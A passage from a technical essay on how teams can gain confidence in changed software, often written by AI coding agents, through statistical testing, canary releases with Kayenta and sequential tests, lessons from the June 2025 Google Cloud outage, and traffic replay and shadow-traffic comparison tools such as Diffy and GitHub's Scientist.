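The arithmetic treats requests as independent trials with the same chance of failure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, doubt this because inputs that trigger a fault tend to arrive together, and a first failure can corrupt the program's state and make later failures more likely. Suppose 1,000 customers send 100 requests each, and whether a fault appears depends entirely on how a customer's account is set up. The team has 100,000 requests but only about 1,000 independent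 trials, so the upper limit rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 1,000. Salako and Zhao even find situations in which a run without failures justifies less confidence than a run with some, because closely dependent requests could also produce a long run without failures.

The test requests must also resemble the ones the program will receive later. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A week of orders from one country handled without errors is poor evidence that the program will work for customers in a country with different taxes and address formats.

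The oracle must also recognise every failure. If it catches only one in ten, the upper limit on the overall failure rate becomes roughly 30/n. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that vague records can mislead an assessor even when the oracle works. If a log records that a car's safety monitor made a mistake but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, an assessor who tries to be cautious can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

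Finally, the program must stay the same. Strictly, each change resets n to zero, which is awkward for teams whose agents change the program many times a day. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a reliability claim should name the version it covers and the changes that require a new assessment.

Some of the earlier evidence may carry over. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that fatality-free miles driven by an old version of a self-driving car count in full towards a new version if the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. But the team is still trying to find out whether a change has made the program worse, and with less certainty the old evidence counts for much less. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 clean driving scenarios in one setting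 replaced only about 120 in another.

### The limit for very reliable systems

These numbers are manageable for a shop that can tolerate an occasional wrong price, but not for a system that must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such high reliability. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

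Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit with a different argument. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, should expect an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. To expect an even chance of it running correctly for another billion hours, that person would need to have already seen it run for a billion hours without a failure.

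Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't remove the limit, because frequent faults appear first and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test records in which almost 12 times as much total testing increased the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. A company with 10,000 servers accumulates 5,000 years of execution in six months, so a large web service can expose faults that would probably never appear in a small one, though it would still need an oracle to detect them.

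Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, though later writers often credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible for its owner, and faster computers have made extensive simulated testing practical. As more testing becomes feasible, they write, doubts about the test equipment and the oracle matter more than the number of tests. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also defends measurement, arguing that it is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all.

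One way around the limit is to start with a weaker claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this might work for a new type of aircraft. Before the first flights, regulators need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. Six months without a failure then supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six. Canary releases use similar logic on a much shorter timescale. This approach works best when an early failure would be tolerable. For an aircraft, most of the initial confidence must still come from evidence gathered before anyone flies.

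Premise 2 therefore has a problem with severe failures. A failure may matter because it is catastrophic, and its acceptable rate may be too low to verify with any practical amount of traffic.

### Faults that give no signal

In the arithmetic so far, p is small but greater than zero. For some faults, p is zero or close to it the whole time the team is watching.

A security hole that nobody has attacked is the clearest case of a fault that stays hidden in running code. Suppose the shop decides whether a customer is a member by reading a field that the customer's browser sends. Ordinary browsers send the true value, so recorded and live requests all produce the discount the shop intended. But anyone who edits the field can claim the member discount. The failure rate on ordinary traffic is almost useless for judging this risk, because an attacker chooses the input and can repeat it at will.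 Even after an attack, the shop's records would contain only what looks like a normal order from a member.

Some code runs only on rare dates. If an offer to members ends on 31 December and the code that ends it is faulty, even three million requests in June will not run that code, and every member's order may be wrong in January. Engineers can find the fault earlier by running the program with its clock set forward, but only if someone thinks to try that date.

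Slow data corruption meets the first two conditions immediately and the third much later. Suppose the program adds each discount to a running total for the member's annual statement, but adds it twice whenever a network delay makes it retry the order. Every customer still pays the right price, but the stored totals become increasingly wrong. A test that saves a total and reads it back will pass because, as *TinyMonOS* warns, code that writes and reads its own data gives consistent results even when it is wrong. An invariant requiring each total to equal the sum of the discounts on the member's orders would expose the fault within days.

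When code writes private data to logs, the wrong output exists from the start but may go unchecked. An agent might add a line to the discount calculation that logs each member's name and address, perhaps to help with debugging, while the customer still receives the correct response. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) describes the general problem, in which most of a program's final state can be wrong while the oracle examines only the parts that are right. A tool that scans logs for card numbers would catch some of these leaks, but might miss a health complaint that a customer typed into a delivery note.

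Code that is correct but hard to change never meets the second condition, because no value is wrong. Suppose the agent copies the discount rule into the programs for checkout, invoices and refunds, and all three copies work. When the shop raises the discount to $3, somebody must find every copy, and if they miss the one in the refunds program, refunds will be wrong.

### What reading can reveal without a trigger

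Someone reading the code can find these faults before it runs, without waiting for an attacker, for January or for a member who buys five items. The evidence may be a membership field that comes from the browser, a comparison with a date, an addition inside a retry, an instruction that logs an address, or the same rule in three places. Reading one line can also cover many inputs, because that line determines what happens to all of them. For example, anyone who knows the offer can see that "items + 2" is wrong without trying an order.

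But a reader will find a fault only if they look at the right line, work out its effect and know what the program should do. Someone who has never heard of the offer has no reason to object to "items + 2". Sometimes the evidence is spread across the codebase. For example, the code that retries an order may be in a file that the change doesn't touch.

Reading the code could reveal any of these faults, but we can't assume that it usually does. Every developer in the Berkeley experiment missed at least one known vulnerability, and Microsoft's reviewers seldom commented on security. Comparable detection rates for rare dates, slow corruption and private data in logs are hard to find. A team that has thought of a danger may do better to build the missing trigger or oracle, for instance by forging the membership field or setting the clock forward. Reading has its clearest advantage with dangers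 that nobody thought to test for, though its success depends on who is reading and how closely.

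## Canary releases

In a canary release, part of the service runs the new version, and real users supply the inputs. Nobody has to imagine a danger in advance; the team only has to measure something that the danger affects. Engineers call this part of the service the canary, after the birds that succumbed to dangerous gases in coal mines before the miners did. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's Site Reliability Workbook, reports that new programs and configurations trigger most incidents at Google, so the moment of release is a sensible time to check.

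Large companies already rely on canaries. In LaunchDarkly's *Performing Automated Canary Analysis Across a Diverse Set of Cloud Platforms*, speakers from Netflix and Google say that almost everyone at Netflix uses its internal canary system, and that most Google releases get a canary analysis without anyone setting it up. Google Cloud quotes an estimate by Waze, the navigation app company, that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. The estimate appears in material promoting Google's release tools, so it may be too high.

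### The procedure

Suppose the shop from the discount example handles 1,000 requests a second, and a coding agent has rewritten its checkout. A canary would work like this:

1. The team randomly picks a small share of traffic, say 1%, for the new version, and an equal share for the comparison group, called the control.
2. Engineers start the new version on a few servers and a fresh copy of the old version on the same number. The existing servers handle everything else.
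3. Monitoring software records the same measurements for both groups, such as error rates and response times.
4. A statistical test compares the two sets of measurements.
5. If the new version is no worse, the team increases its exposure in stages until it serves everyone. If it is worse, the team rolls it back.

Monitoring has to measure the old and new versions separately. In an example from Google, a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service is then 1%, which could be mistaken for ordinary noise, but the new version's own error rate makes the problem obvious.

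Google recommends choosing perhaps no more than a dozen measurements, starting with those that best reflect problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without harming users, which can cause false alarms. Operators who get too many false alarms may start ignoring the canary or switch it off. Each measurement must also cover a period no longer than the canary itself. If a 30-minute canary uses a count of errors over the past hour, it can fail because of an unrelated problem that happened before it started.

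A canary also has to run long enough, and at the right time of day, to receive a representative mix of requests. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at night may not reveal them. Google says these requirements often conflict, and suggests widening the canary in stages. Engineers check for obvious signs such as crashes in a small early stage, then for subtler signs in larger stages.

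### Why the control should be a fresh copy

A newly started copy of the old version makes a fairer comparison than the copies already running on the shop's other servers, because a program that has run for weeks differs from one that started five minutes ago. The older copy has filled its cache, a store of frequently used data that lets it answer faster, and its memory use has settled, so a perfectly good new version can look slow next to it. The bias can also favor the new version. If the old version has gradually accumulated wasted memory, a new version with the same fault will look better because it has just started.

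*Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for Spinnaker, a widely used open-source release management tool, therefore tells teams to deploy the control at the same time as the canary, with the same size and the same type and amount of traffic. This is stricter than Google's chapter, which treats the rest of the service as the control.

Replacing the old version everywhere and comparing measurements before and after is even riskier. If the shop releases on a Monday, it may be comparing weekday customers with weekend ones.

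### How Kayenta reaches a verdict

In 2018, Google and Netflix released Kayenta, an open-source program that automates the comparison. It grew out of Netflix's internal canary system and works with Spinnaker. Kaul and Phillips argue in *Introducing Kayenta* that people who compare graphs by eye struggle to separate real problems from noise and can't keep up with many releases a day.

For each measurement, Kayenta collects a series of readings from the canary and another from the control, then removes extreme values. By default it applies the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the readings together and checks whether one group's readings tend to rank higher. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, a measurement passes if the test finds no significant difference; otherwise Kayenta labels it "high" or "low".

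Kayenta then combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, using weights the team has chosen. Spinnaker suggests starting with a three-hour canary divided into one-hour runs, with at least 50 readings of each measurement per run. A run that scores below 75 fails the canary immediately, and the final run must score at least 95 to pass. Teams can also configure Kayenta so that a person decides when the score is borderline.

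Combining measurements can hide a failure, because a group still passes when one of its measurements fails and the others pass. Normal response times and memory use could therefore outweigh a sharp rise in errors, unless the people who set up the automated analysis marked the error rate as critical, in which case its failure makes the entire canary fail.

### How many requests a comparison needs

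The rule of three applies when a team sees no failures. In a canary release, the team usually has to compare two error rates above zero, and the number of requests it needs depends mainly on the gap between them.

The team first chooses how often it is willing to be wrong. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the two versions are equally good, commonly 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, commonly 80%. If the old version's error rate is p₁ and the new version's is p₂, each group needs about this many requests:

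n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many requests.

Suppose the new checkout raises the error rate from 0.10% to 0.15%. The formula gives about 78,000 requests in each group. The shop's canary receives 10 requests a second, so it needs a little over two hours to collect that many.

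Suppose the agent changed only the code for gift vouchers, which handles 5% of requests, and the change doubles their error rate from 0.10% to 0.20%. The error rate across all requests rises only to 0.105%, and detecting that takes about 6.4 million requests per group, or more than a week. If the shop measures voucher requests separately, it needs about 23,500 of them per group, which arrive within 13 hours.

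| What the team measures | Change in error rate | Requests needed in each group | Time at 10 requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, when the fault affects the whole checkout | 0.10% to 0.15% | 78,000 | 2.2 hours |
| All requests, when the fault affects only vouchers | 0.10% to 0.105% | 6.4 million | 7.4 days |
| Voucher requests only | 0.10% to 0.20% | 23,500 voucher requests, among 470,000 of all kinds | 13 hours |

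Measuring the feature separately works well when the team knows which requests a change affects. Those requests are easy to identify for a change to vouchers, but harder when an agent edits a function that half the shop's programs use. All these figures, like the rule of three, depend on requests being independent.

### False alarms

Each additional measurement increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the two versions are equally good and the team tests 20 independent measurements at the 5% level. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. With 12 measurements, the chance of a false alarm is still about 46%.

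The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 measurements is then tested at the 0.25% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. The correction works even when the measurements are related, but it makes real faults harder to detect, so the shop would need about 149,000 requests in each group, up from 78,000, to detect the rise to 0.15%. Other corrections limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. They usually need less data but allow more false alarms.

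Checking the same measurement repeatedly causes a similar problem. Tests like Mann-Whitney keep to their stated false-alarm rate only if the team runs them once, at a time chosen beforehand. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix kept rerunning these tests during canaries, hoping to catch problems early. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical and ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. The Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 of them, and another common test in 64.

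Their alternative is a sequential test, which remains valid however often anyone looks. It estimates the whole distribution of a measurement for each version, draws a margin of error around each estimate, and raises an alarm when the two margins no longer overlap. If α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and n is the number of readings, the margins are:

- For a single look: √[ln(2/α) ÷ 2n]
- For any number of looks: 0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) ÷ n]

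At 10,000 readings and a 5% level, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points for a single look and 2.8 for any number of looks. Because the margin doubles, the team needs about four times as many readings for the same precision. In return, the team can stop a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the same 100 simulated canaries, the sequential test raised no false alarms.

Lindon and colleagues also describe two real canaries at Netflix. The sequential test took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly, and 11 seconds to detect a fault that stopped playback on some devices. The previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Comparing whole distributions also helped, because a new version can leave the average delay unchanged while making the slowest starts slower. Netflix gets far more traffic than most companies, so a company whose canary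 receives ten requests a second can't expect to match these results.

Error counts need a different method, because traffic rises and falls during the day. The test in Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses only which version produced each error. If two equally reliable versions receive equal traffic, the next error is equally likely to come from either at any time of day. If the canary's error rate is 0.15% and the control's is 0.10%, about 60% of the errors will come from the canary. The test keeps a running ratio of how well an uneven split explains the errors so far to how well an even split does, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. For equally reliable versions, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

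Teams can save more time by adjusting for known differences between the devices in each group. In a Netflix canary analysed in *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), this adjustment clearly shortened the test.

### What a clean comparison can miss

Some faults appear only after the canary has ended. Suppose the new checkout leaks memory, failing to release 100 megabytes an hour that it no longer needs, on a server with 8 gigabytes to spare. It will crash after about 80 hours, but it will lose only 300 megabytes during a three-hour canary. A team that tracks memory use could spot the trend. Spinnaker recommends tracking how close a service is to its limits, though Google's chapter puts less weight on memory than on errors and response times. Frequent releases can hide the leak for months because each one restarts the program,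 so the crashes may begin only when the team stops releasing, such as over a holiday.

A small canary group can also leave out the customers who would expose a bug. If 50 business customers have an unusual tax setting, a random 1% sample of customers has a 60% chance of including none of them. The problem is worse if a team starts with its own employees or a single country, because more traffic from the same group won't add the missing customers.

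Groups meant to be random can still end up biased. Lindon and Malek describe one experiment in which the assignment code was faulty and another in which data cleaning removed users from the new version's group based on their results. They recommend continuously testing whether each group contains the expected number of users. This could also expose a new version that crashes before it sends any data, since its users would be missing.

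The two versions may also share a database. Suppose the new checkout's queries slow the database so much that everyone's response time rises from 50 to 200 milliseconds. The control slows down as much as the canary, so comparing them shows no difference. Google warns about this and recommends also checking metrics against absolute limits, such as a maximum acceptable response time. These limits would catch the slow queries, but not wrong data that the canary writes and the control reads without an error.

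### The June 2025 Google Cloud outage

On 12 June 2025, a worldwide Google Cloud outage lasted three hours and affected more than 70 cloud products, as well as Gmail, Google Drive and Google Meet (Google Workspace, 2025). Ventrata, a company whose checkout was disrupted, reproduced Google's full incident report for its customers in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May, Google added further quota checks and released them region by region. The new code couldn't handle a blank field, but it ran only when a certain kind of policy existed. None did at the time, so the failing code "was never exercised during this rollout", according to Google's report.

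Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields was inserted. In an early account, Google Workspace attributed this to an automated update. Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds, the new code ran for the first time, and Service Control began crashing everywhere.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The feature had an off switch, which they finished applying within 40 minutes. But in some large regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The outage also took down Google's status page, so Google didn't post its first public notice until about an hour after the crashes began.

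More canary traffic before 12 June would not have helped, because no request could reach the faulty code. The staged release tested the program in each region, but the new data that triggered the fault reached all regions at once.

Google announced several remedies for this. It promised to put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag, a setting that turns code on or off without a new release, and to leave the flag off by default. Engineers can then enable the feature one region at a time, starting with internal projects. Google says a flag would have caught this fault before it reached customers. That is convincing if a policy with blank fields had existed while engineers were enabling the feature. If the policy had arrived after they had enabled it everywhere, Service Control would still have crashed everywhere. Google will also spread copied data gradually, with enough time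 to detect problems, which covers that case.

Google also promised to isolate Service Control's functions so that requests can continue when a check fails. This seems reasonable for quota checks but riskier for checks that decide who may read private data. The remaining measures include randomly spaced restarts, better communication with customers, monitoring that keeps working during an outage, better testing, and better static analysis, in which software examines code without running it.

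The outage is a strong argument against relying on canaries alone, but it doesn't show that human review would have prevented it. Google says it reviews nearly every change, so a reviewer probably read this code and didn't notice that it lacked error handling. Google's list of remedies does not include more human review.

Netflix already runs canary releases for data. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes a system that tests changes to the company's catalogue data on production traffic and detects problems in under ten minutes. Corrupt data can produce a response that looks normal, such as a valid message that a film doesn't exist, according to sysdesign-wiki's notes on the same system (*behavioral metric over technical metric*). Netflix therefore monitors how many customers start playing something, which proved more reliable than error rates or response times. A similar canary for quota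 policies might have confined Google's outage to a small area.

Staged releases can also fail because the staging doesn't work. A month before the June outage, a configuration change at Google disabled a feature flag by mistake. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025), the safety checks that should have enforced a gradual rollout never triggered, and the change spread rapidly, causing problems that lasted almost nine hours. In February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter for Google's Gemini models caused errors for nearly two hours. Google Cloud (2026) traces them to code that ran only for certain requests.

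### More changes than canaries can test

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's measurements and make the system harder to understand when something goes wrong. If each canary takes three hours, a service can run eight a day. If AI agents produce 40 changes a day for that service, each canary has to include five of them.

A canary that combines several changes is more likely to fail. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault that the canary would detect, a canary with one change fails 2% of the time, compared with about 10% for five changes and 33% for 20. Each failure also delays the good changes in the same batch. Google recommends small releases partly because they are easier to roll back.

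The measurements show that the new version is worse, but not which change is responsible. Engineers could keep halving the batch and retesting, which would find one faulty change among five in at most three more canaries, or nine hours. An error message that points to a specific line might identify the faulty change in minutes, but a small rise in response times produces no such message. The search is harder for a team that has stopped reading its changes, because nobody on the team knows what is in them.

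Sequential tests ease the shortage less than Netflix's 11-second result suggests. They stop early when a version is clearly bad, but most changes are presumably fine, and the test of a good change has to run until it can rule out a meaningful difference. By the formulas from Lindon and colleagues, ruling out a difference of more than one percentage point anywhere in a distribution takes about 350,000 readings from each version if the results are checked only once, and about 1.3 million if they are monitored continuously. With one reading per request, the shop's canary would need 37 hours to collect 1.3 million. Giving the canary 10% of the shop's traffic would cut this to under four hours, but would expose ten times as many customers to any fault.

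A team could also put each change behind its own feature flag and assign users to each flag independently, so that many canaries run at once. Large companies run online experiments this way. But the changes may interact. Lindon and Malek also note that assignment systems become more complex as more experiments run at once, which makes assignment faults more likely.

Some evidence suggests that teams using AI are already releasing changes less safely. Bhati cites a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, a Google research programme. Organisations that used more AI delivered software faster but less stably. The survey can't show that AI caused the instability or that canaries were overloaded, but we would expect this pattern if changes were arriving faster than teams could check them.

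## Traffic replay and shadow traffic

A canary release compares two groups of customers, so ordinary differences between the groups can be mistaken for effects of the new version. Traffic replay and shadow traffic avoid this problem by sending the same request to both versions and comparing the responses.

Comparing responses one by one finds some faults much faster than a canary does. In the voucher example, the new code failed one extra voucher request in 1,000, or one request in 20,000 overall, and a canary needed about 6.4 million requests in each group to detect the rise. A comparison needs only one mismatch. About 60,000 requests give a 95% chance of at least one, and the shop receives that many in a minute. This assumes that only the fault makes the two versions disagree and that the team can safely run every request twice, neither of which is easy to arrange.

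### From captured request to comparison

Suppose the shop wants to replay yesterday's orders against a checkout that an agent has rewritten. The work goes like this:

1. Software on some of the shop's servers copies incoming requests and stores them.
2. The team replaces names, addresses and card numbers with invented ones.
3. Engineers restore the prices, stock and customer accounts that the requests relied on, using a copy of the database from the moment recording began. They also build imitations of outside services, such as the payment company.
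4. They start the old and new versions on identical copies of that data and send the recorded requests to both.
5. Software compares the responses field by field and lists the differences for someone to explain.

Large companies usually record only a sample of their traffic. *ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang et al., 2024) describes a Meta system that replays traffic to about a thousand services and machine-learning models to find changes that make them slower or more wasteful. The median service records 0.03% of its requests. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra et al., 2026) covers recommendation services at Meta that record between one in 14,800 and one in 100,000 requests.

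Those rates suit a company with billions of users. If the shop recorded one request in 14,800, it would collect about 970 requests in four hours, and the chance that any of them would expose the voucher fault would be less than 5%. Replaying the same 970 requests a thousand times would put the new version under load but wouldn't add any new kinds of order.

Removing personal data can also remove the input that triggers a bug. If the new checkout fails on names with an apostrophe, replacing "O'Brien" with "Customer 41" hides the fault. According to *Migrating Netflix to GraphQL Safely*, by Shin, Shikhare and Emmanuel, Netflix avoided the privacy problem by leaving personal data out of its replay tests. That is safer for customers, but the code that handles their personal details then needs a different check.

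### Recordings and live copies

With shadow traffic, software copies each request to the new version as it arrives, without recording it first, while the old version answers the customer. *What is Traffic Mirroring?* (2026) calls the copy "fire-and-forget" because the system that answers the customer doesn't wait for the new version. A team that wants to compare responses has to collect them separately. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, explains in *Mirror production traffic to test environment with VPC Traffic Mirroring* that it can copy requests at the network level, so a team doesn't have to install extra software in the path of live traffic.

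With live copying, the new version receives current requests and can read current data, and engineers don't have to store customers' requests. Recording requests lets engineers replay them. If an order exposes a fault, they can fix the code and replay that order, whereas with live copying they would have to wait for a similar one.

Recordings also go out of date as prices, stock and accounts change. Nadgowda and colleagues' system normally uses requests from the previous one to four hours, and one Meta advertising service in Chow and colleagues' paper needs recordings from the past hour. Another Meta service, which ranks posts for the news feed, uses live copies because its owners found them simpler to set up.

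### When identical code disagrees

Two copies of the same program often give different responses to the same request. One may stamp an order at 12:00:01 and the other at 12:00:02, or each may choose a promotional banner at random. If the comparison reports these harmless differences, engineers will struggle to find the differences caused by a fault.

Twitter built a tool called Diffy to estimate this noise (*Diffy*, 2015). It sends every request to the new version and to two copies of the old one. Because the two old copies run the same code, any disagreement between them must be noise. Diffy measures how often each field differs between the old copies, and how often it differs between the new version and one of the old copies. If the two rates are about the same, it ignores the field.

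The rates for the shop's faulty member discount might look like this:

| Field in the response | Old copies disagree | New and old disagree | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of order | 100% | 100% | Noise |
| Banner, chosen at random from two | 50% | 50% | Noise |
| Discount | 0% | 14% | Investigate |

Diffy has to collect these rates over many requests because the result of a single request can be misleading. On half of the requests, the two old copies return the same banner by chance, and on half of those the new version returns the other one. A tool that checked each request separately would therefore raise a false alarm on 25% of all requests.

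This method can miss a fault in a noisy field. Suppose the agent breaks the random choice, and the new version always shows the first banner. Its banner will still differ from an old copy's half the time, so the table won't change. To find the fault, the team would have to compare how often each version shows each banner.

Removing the noise is better where possible. When GitHub compared two ways of merging code, many mismatches occurred because each version read the clock separately. GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* reports that those mismatches disappeared after engineers passed the same time to both. For other differences, engineers have to decide what counts as the same response. Netflix's engineers, for example, weren't sure whether an empty list was more correct than no list, or whether the difference was noise. They copied the old behaviour as far as possible because they couldn't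 easily check how well the apps would handle errors.

Gulzar, Zhu and Han (2019) report in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* that hundreds of teams at Google have adopted tests that run two versions on the same input and compare the output. They found that the results are often noisy and can change from run to run, and that these comparisons supplement more detailed tests rather than replace them.

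### Payments, emails and other side effects

Replaying a request to view a product is usually harmless, but replaying an order could charge the customer again and send a second confirmation email. The team must block those actions or redirect them to an imitation service.

Twitter's *diffy* ignores the types of web request that normally create, change or delete data unless an engineer turns them on, according to its instructions. On Meta's largest platform, ServiceLab discards database writes. It also blocks calls to other services unless the owner has put them on an approved list, because software can't reliably tell which calls have side effects.

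Blocking an action also prevents the new version from running code that depends on the action's result. If the shop's imitation payment service approves every card, replay will never test what the checkout does when a bank declines one. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that blocking and imitation can make ServiceLab miss problems. They estimate that it misses 32% of performance regressions on Meta's largest platform, a rate they consider acceptable. That figure covers only regressions that Meta later traced to a particular change, and it excludes wrong answers.

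Reads can cause damage too. Chow and colleagues did not worry about the load that replay places on shared services, because real users create far more, but Nadgowda and colleagues point out that a crash can do damage out of proportion to the traffic that caused it. In one incident, a proposed change to a ranking program sent malformed data to a prediction service that also handled real users' requests. A single bad request was enough to disable a machine, which then couldn't serve anyone until engineers restarted it.

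Meta now uses three protections. It sends replayed requests to separate copies of a service where it can afford them, it confines other requests to a few machines, and its monitors cancel a test if a shared service starts to fail. Over 90 days, the separate copies of one ranking service crashed or stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the machines that serve users, although many were repeats of the same crash. During a different three-month period, the monitors cancelled about 5% of that service's tests. Replay keeps the new version's answers from reaching users, but its other effects can still reach them unless the team isolates the new version.

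### How one wrong write spoils the rest

Suppose the shop has three lamps left, and a replayed order is for all of them. The old version sells the lamps, but the new version wrongly rejects the order, so its copy of the database still lists three. From then on, the old version will show the lamp as "sold out" and the new one will show it as "in stock", even if the code that displays stock is correct.

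One fault can produce hundreds of differences this way. It can also hide other faults, because once the team knows why lamp orders differ and starts ignoring those differences, a second fault that affects lamp orders will look like the first.

The most precise remedy is to copy the old version's data to the new version before each request, but this is slow for a large database. A team with a recording can instead stop at the first unexplained difference, fix it and start again, or replay only requests that don't depend on each other. ServiceLab treats requests as independent by default, but if a service's requests depend on each other, its team can record all of them and replay them in order.

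Sampling makes it harder to replay requests that depend on earlier ones. If the shop records one request in 14,800, it will often record a customer paying for a basket but not the requests that filled it. Nadgowda and colleagues say that their replay preserves the contents of requests but not users' sessions or how requests overlapped, so it could miss a fault that appears only when two customers buy the last lamp at the same moment.

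Another approach lets the new version read live data but not change it, so the data can't diverge. Durieux, Hamadi and Monperrus (2016) did this in *Production-Driven Patch Generation and Validation*, an early experiment in checking machine-written code against live traffic. Monperrus later wrote the argument for ending mandatory human review. When a Java program failed, the paper's tool, Itzal, generated possible fixes and tested each one on copies of users' requests. It discarded any fix that changed the program's response to a request the original had handled successfully. Itzal couldn't write to the database, so it couldn't repair code that changed stored data, a problem the researchers left to future work.

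### Comparison inside a running program

GitHub's Scientist library compares two pieces of code within one program, so a team doesn't need a second copy of the service. A programmer marks the old code as the control and the new code as the candidate. When a request reaches this code, Scientist runs both versions in random order, records their results and how long they took, and returns the control's result. If the candidate crashes, Scientist records the error and the user still gets the control's result.

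The old and new code read the same live data, which avoids most of the work of restoring state. The data can still change between the two runs, so GitHub's *Scientist!* suggests starting with a trial in which both sides run the old code, to see how often the results differ. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) warns against using the library on code with side effects. For a new storage system, GitHub recommends writing to both the old and new systems and using Scientist to compare what they return on reads.

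This kind of comparison can find mismatches that remain after a thorough review, as it did when GitHub rewrote its merge code. Merging combines two people's edits to the same project, and a mistake can damage their work. The engineer who led the rewrite had thoroughly reviewed the new code but thought it would be reckless to assume it was ready. GitHub first ran the old and new versions on 1% of merge requests and fixed the mismatches over four days. It then ran the comparison on every request for 24 hours and found no more mismatches. In total, it compared tens of millions of merges.

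One mismatch showed that the new code lacked an entire step for choosing the starting point of a merge, an omission the engineer's review had missed. The comparison also exposed two faults in the old code that had gone unnoticed for years. In one case, the old program had merged a file with 768 conflicting edits and reported success. It reported the number of conflicts through a channel that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256, so 768 became zero, which means "no conflicts".

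### The old version as the oracle

Diffy's premise is that if the old and new versions of a program respond similarly to a large and varied enough set of requests, the new version has introduced no faults. This works for a rewrite or an optimisation, which should leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

*We Rewrote JSONata with AI in a Day, Saved $500K/Year* (Barak, 2026) describes a rewrite at Reco, a security company. An AI system produced 13,000 lines of code in seven hours, for $400 in model fees, to replace a program that searches security events for suspicious patterns. Reco then ran both programs on live events for several days while still using the old program's results. It fixed the differences it found and switched to the new program after three days with no differences. Reco also reviewed the code during that week, so its experience supports using such a comparison alongside review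 but is much weaker evidence for dropping review.

The comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share. GitHub's old merge script already behaved differently from the version of Git on its users' computers, and tens of millions of matching merges could not reveal the problem. Years later, users still regularly complained that GitHub's website refused merges their own computers could perform. GitHub (2023) attributes these refusals to extra code for choosing a merge's starting point. Its engineers eventually replaced the merge code again, again using Scientist to compare the versions.

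When the old version crashes, it gives no response to compare with the new version's. Itzal could check that a fix prevented the crash, but not that the user would then get the right response. New features have a similar problem, because recorded traffic contains no requests that use them. Replay can still show whether a new feature has affected the existing ones.

Changes to existing behaviour are harder. Suppose the shop asks an agent to raise the member discount from $2 to $3 an item and keep the $20 limit, but the agent removes the limit by mistake. Replay shows the following:

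| Order | Old discount | New discount | Correct new discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member, 5 items | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Member, 5 items | $10 | $15 | $15 |
| Member, 10 items | $20 | $30 | $20 |

The results for the last two orders both differ from the old version's, but only the ten-item order is wrong. If the team sets the software to ignore changes in members' discounts, the mistake will be hidden along with the intended change. If the team writes a rule that calculates the correct new discount, the rule will catch the mistake, but it is then the oracle, and the old version is no longer needed for those orders.

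Someone therefore has to judge the differences, which can be easy when there are few. *Shadow Shipping* (Maurin, 2025) describes running old and new decision rules side by side at the software company Mergify. Across thousands of requests, the results differed for one user, the person who had asked for the change.

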